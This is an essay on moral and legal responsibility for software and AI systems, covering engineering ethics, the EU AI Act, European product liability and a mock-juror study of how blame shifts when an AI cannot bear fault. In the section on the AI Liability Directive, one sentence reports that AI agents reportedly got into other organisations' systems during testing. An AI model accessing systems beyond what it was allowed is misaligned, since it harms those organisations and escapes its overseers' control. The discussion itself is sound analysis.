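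Goetze's account makes the limit harder to find because it ties the strength of an entanglement to how important the connection is to a person's identity. This suggests that a devoted engineer owes more than a colleague who cares only about the salary. Goetze can reply that people are sometimes morally required to see themselves in a certain role, whether or not they care about it, but then the duty comes from the role rather than from how much it matters to them.

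A better limit depends on what the person chose to take part in, what power she had over it and what she gained. Muslims with no connection to the attackers had not chosen to take part in the attacks and had no control over them. The clerk who typed the bus driver's missed appointments into a database had no say in how they would be used, so she owes very little. The engineer chose the target and can explain it. The company sold the software, kept the profit and can buy insurance, so it should pay.

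The opposite abuse is at least as likely. A chief executive who announces that the company "takes full responsibility" may hope that nobody will ask whether it was negligent. The duties a company has even when it is not at fault are a minimum, and meeting them does not settle whether somebody did wrong.

### Responsibility that looks ahead

A defence contractor built a shoulder-held missile launcher to a specification that required it to destroy a certain type of helicopter at 1,000 yards with 97 per cent efficiency. The launcher did better than that, but a software error sometimes made it overheat, and the burns killed the person holding it. When the government withheld the final payment, the company sued, arguing that its product fully met the specification.

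Gotterbarn (2001) tells this story to show what happens when engineers treat a job as a crossword puzzle, with no duty beyond filling in the squares. Gotterbarn distinguishes negative responsibility, which is about finding reasons why someone is exempt from blame, from positive responsibility, which is about what people ought to do for those their work affects. Positive responsibility can apply to several people in different degrees, including people far from the immediate cause, whereas the negative approach tends to stop at one culprit.

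Responsibility also continues after the failure. In one of Gotterbarn's examples, a consultant, Fred, supplies a government with a cheaper accounting system. The screens contain every field in the contract, but in a different order from the paper forms, so the clerks jump back and forth between screens. They complain, and senior managers return to the old, wasteful system. Gotterbarn holds Fred more responsible than the designer of the screens, because Fred knew that the manager who had briefed him did not understand the clerks' daily work. Fred now ought to go to the senior managers and try to save the new system. He also ought to change how his company designs the next one. Other software developers who learn about the failure then have a duty to avoid repeating it.

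*A critique of positive responsibility in computing* (2008) objects that such ideals are vague and impossible to meet, and that nobody has the authority to impose their view of what society needs. The objection fails in the case of the missile launcher, since nobody needs a theory of social needs to see that a weapon should not kill its user. It is stronger against Gotterbarn's further demand that professionals try to maximise the good their products do for everyone affected. An engineer at the booking company cannot decide how a society should share out scarce medical appointments, but she can ask what happens to an urgent patient when two people arrive for one slot and tell her customers the answer.

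### Five rules for people who make and use software

In 2010, the computer scientist Keith Miller began a collective effort to write down who is responsible for "computing artifacts", meaning software and the devices that depend on it. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts*, report that more than 50 people from nine countries had signed the result, which anyone may sign. In shortened form, the five rules are:

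1. People who design, develop or deploy an artifact are morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects. They share this responsibility with others who do the same and with people who knowingly use it.
2. Responsibility is not a fixed quantity, so one person's share does not shrink just because more people become involved. Each is answerable for the effects that he or she could reasonably foresee.
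3. People who knowingly use an artifact are morally responsible for that use.
4. People can make or use an artifact responsibly only if they make a reasonable effort to consider the sociotechnical system around it, which includes the people, customs and laws that affect how it works.
5. People who make, promote or evaluate an artifact should not deceive users about it, its foreseeable effects or the system around it.

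Under the second rule, none of the three parties that skipped the dose check could claim to bear only a third of the responsibility. The fourth rule would have required the booking company to consider how clinics schedule urgent patients. The fifth rule applies to a vendor that advertises "99.5% accuracy" without defining accuracy.

Grodzinsky and colleagues add that someone who plans to use an artifact for an unintended purpose should first ask its creator whether that is safe. This is sensible advice for a clinic that wants to use a check-up scheduler for suspected cancers, but it is less helpful when a police force wants to misuse a camera system, because the supplier may want the extra sale.

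The rules are clearest about the period before a harm. They do not specify who should pay afterwards or how much, and they give a victim nothing to enforce.

### What the law asks that morality does not

Courts can order a company to pay, but the rules of proof they need can leave a real wrong uncompensated. Suppose again that there is a one in three chance that a woman's cancer spread because of the seven-week wait. In many legal systems, a claimant has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. Every woman in this position could therefore lose, although the clinic harmed a third of them. Paying each woman a third of her losses would cost the clinic about as much as fully compensating the women it harmed. Some courts allow such awards for a lost chance.

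The law can also make someone pay compensation without blaming them. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a Harvard group's proposal to treat AI systems somewhat as medieval English law treated animals. The proposal classifies systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them. New York City's chatbot for small businesses, which told owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, is compared to a harmless breed of dog. Nobody programmed it to give that advice, but the city would have to correct the mistake and compensate anyone harmed. A system that helps to prioritise emergency patients is compared to a more dangerous dog and needs closer regulation. Copied and modified open-source models are compared to foxes, and dangerous systems that nobody controls are compared to wolves.

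A system with a fixed task nearly always has an owner, so most systems in this class are comparable to dogs. The comparison does not settle how the owner and the designer, who corresponds to the dog's breeder, should divide the cost of compensation.

### The EU AI Act and the purpose of a system

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems before and during use. It calls the developer the "provider". Breaking the Act can lead to a fine, but the Act gives injured people no right to compensation.

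Many of its duties depend on a system's intended purpose, which is the use, including its context and conditions, that the provider states in the instructions, the technical documentation and any sales material. A company therefore cannot advertise one use and then rely on a narrower one in the manual.

The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants or agencies use to assess benefit claims. Providers have to manage the risks, check the training data, document the system and make it record events automatically. Deployers have to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. They also have to tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them.

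A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. Suppose a hospital buys software for scheduling routine check-ups but uses it to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. Emergency triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the hospital becomes the provider. The same happens to a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The original provider generally has to cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. This matches the moral view that whoever gives a system a new task becomes a designer of that task.

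Only part of the Act applies so far. Its bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, in August 2025. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, says in an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It has since asked several companies about their safety practices. EU lawmakers have postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, most of which were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would have them apply by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and benefits, and by August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

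### Strict liability for software in Europe

Compensation in Europe depends more on the new Product Liability Directive, which applies strict liability to software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts consider foreseeable uses as well as intended ones. Meeting the specification is therefore not a defence on its own. The contractor's launcher would be defective no matter how many helicopters it destroyed. The bus driver's lawyer could argue that patients are entitled to expect booking software that does not turn away someone with a lump in her breast. The company might answer that the managers created the danger by choosing the double-booking rule.

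The Directive also helps claimants who cannot inspect how a system works. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely.

Because strict liability involves no accusation of wrongdoing, it is the legal counterpart of a duty without fault.

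The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss. An Australian class action settlement now compensates people who received false debts under the Robodebt scheme. A European worker who received a similar false debt would need a legal basis other than the Directive for a claim.

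The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped with some of those other claims. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered disclosure and, in certain cases, presumed that a proven breach of duty had led to the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Jahangir describes renewed calls for such a law after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly got into other organisations' systems during testing. Those cases show a gap in the law, since product liability may not cover an experimental model that a company has never supplied to anyone.

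### Google in Germany, and the law in America

In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries that appear above its search results. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that the court rejected the defences that "users can check for themselves" and that people generally know not to trust AI blindly. It treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business activities.

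Both defences resemble a vendor's claim that a facial recognition match is only a lead, but they are weaker here. Unlike a detective, someone who reads a false summary about a neighbour has little reason to investigate, and the neighbour may never learn why people avoid her. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario because a summary falsely identified him as a sex offender.

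Schneier estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10 per cent and five trillion searches a year. The estimate assumes every search produces a summary, so the true figure must be lower. But even one per cent of that rate would be more than 13 million errors a day, too many for Google to claim that any particular kind of error was a surprise. If the ruling stands, the company will have to improve the summaries, show fewer of them or pay.

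American law is less settled. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that no US jurisdiction has enacted strict liability for AI products. Congress has not passed a law on developers' liability either, though federal proposals exist. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that important gaps remain, especially for the developers of AI models.

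A 2026 Colorado law, which replaced the state's earlier AI Act, covers discrimination claims over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced. Nguyen and colleagues explain that it divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. If a court found a developer 70 per cent at fault and a lender 30 per cent, the developer would be liable for $70,000 of a $100,000 loss and the lender for $30,000.

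Such percentages have to add up to 100, because the victim should not be compensated twice for the same loss. Moral responsibility has no fixed total under the second of the five rules, so a lender that owes 30 per cent of the compensation may still be fully to blame for ignoring complaints.

### When jurors may not blame the machine

If a jury blames the software, the court has nobody to order to pay compensation. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to that blame in an experiment with 199 American mock jurors. Each judged two of four stories about accidental harm involving generative AI. In one, an AI system deletes a business's files. In another, an editor gives an author's manuscript to an AI system, which later leaks it.

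The jurors first assigned percentages of fault to the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

Of the 190 jurors who passed the attention checks for both stories, 69 (36 per cent) blamed the AI in at least one. They did so most often in the two stories where the researchers had given the company a causal role. In a clear case of using the computer as a scapegoat, one juror assigned 65 per cent of the fault to the AI that deleted the files and would not blame the company separately because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

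Whether the blame then shifted to the wrong person depends on who deserved it. Three jurors gave the same first answer about the leaked manuscript, but their second answers illustrate the different possibilities.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer of juror A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer of juror B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
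| Second answer of juror C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share to the company. Juror B scaled up the other three shares in proportion. Juror C increased the victim's and the user's shares and reduced the company's. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the law reduced her compensation by her own share of the fault, she would receive $90,000 under juror A's division and $75,000 under juror C's.

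Nguyen and colleagues call this movement "blame leakage" and measure it in two ways. If the company should absorb everything, jurors B and C both count, and blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73 per cent). If the shares should grow in proportion, only juror C counts, and blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers (27 per cent). The second count omits two answers that had given the AI all the blame, because they left no other shares to scale up. Both counts exclude very small changes.

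The higher figure is fair only if the company should answer for everything its AI does. The lower one is a safer estimate of how often jurors treated victims and users worse than their own first answers implied. Even the lower figure may include jurors who would have changed their answers anyway, because no comparison group divided the fault twice without being told that the AI could not bear any. The jurors also decided alone, like those in the experiments on radiologists, so a real jury might correct some of these shifts or make them worse.

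Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Under this rule, a victim can collect full compensation from any at-fault defendant, even if another is more to blame. This protects the victim when jurors shift blame to a user who has no money, but not when they shift it to the victim alone, which happened in 23 of the 97 answers by the first measure.

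The experiment found little sign that the rule tempts jurors to invent a little fault for a rich company. Jurors who had learned about rules under which a small change in the percentages could greatly change what someone paid or received moved across the critical line in 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had not. One of the ten answers cut the victim's share of the fault from 50 to 49 per cent, when 50 would have left him with nothing.

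A more direct remedy would be to treat the AI's share of fault as the company's, as courts often do with employees. In a Pennsylvania case, a jury found an employee 19 per cent at fault and the employer 45 per cent, and the court held the employer liable for the combined 64 per cent. If judges told jurors in advance that a company is liable for its AI system in the same way, the company would be responsible for any share they assigned to the AI. This suits a system with a fixed task, though a company could fairly object if a user had deliberately bypassed its safeguards.

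### The records an answer needs

A clinic can accept that it owes the bus driver an explanation and still be unable to give one. Decisions like the one about her depend on a chain of models, data sources, settings and people, often in different organisations. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, configuration or thresholds that produced a particular result. With a language model, they may also have no record of the prompt or the documents it retrieved.

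Suppose the software company replaced its model in June, two months after the bus driver's visit. If an investigator enters her details in September, the new model may give an estimate of 30 per cent, and the clinic might conclude that she is mistaken about what happened.

| What the bus driver may ask | Record that would answer it | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts about me went into the estimate? | The inputs and the output for her booking | The clinic or the company |
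| Which version of the software produced it? | Version number and change log | The company |
| Why did the line fall at 40 per cent? | History of the settings, with the name of whoever approved them and the reasons | The clinic |
| Could the receptionist have let me stay? | Staff instructions and a log of overrides | The clinic |
| Had anyone warned you? | Test results, complaints and incident reports | Both |

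The third row is the easiest to overlook because software can save a setting automatically, but a manager has to write down the reason for it.

Designers have to plan early for the records investigators will need. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017) gives the example of vehicles with built-in monitoring systems, which let investigators reconstruct an accident and decide who is accountable for it. A deployer that buys its software should secure access to the supplier's records in the contract, since a supplier facing its own lawsuit has little reason to volunteer them.

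Keeping a full log of a clinic's bookings would create a privacy problem, because the log would show who was ill and when. The clinic can restrict who sees the log and delete entries once the time for bringing a claim has passed.

An organisation should not benefit from failing to keep records. If a clinic cannot show which rule it applied to a patient, it is reasonable to accept her account unless other evidence contradicts it, and also to hold the clinic responsible for the missing record. The clinic could have saved the version number and threshold with each booking by adding two fields to its database.
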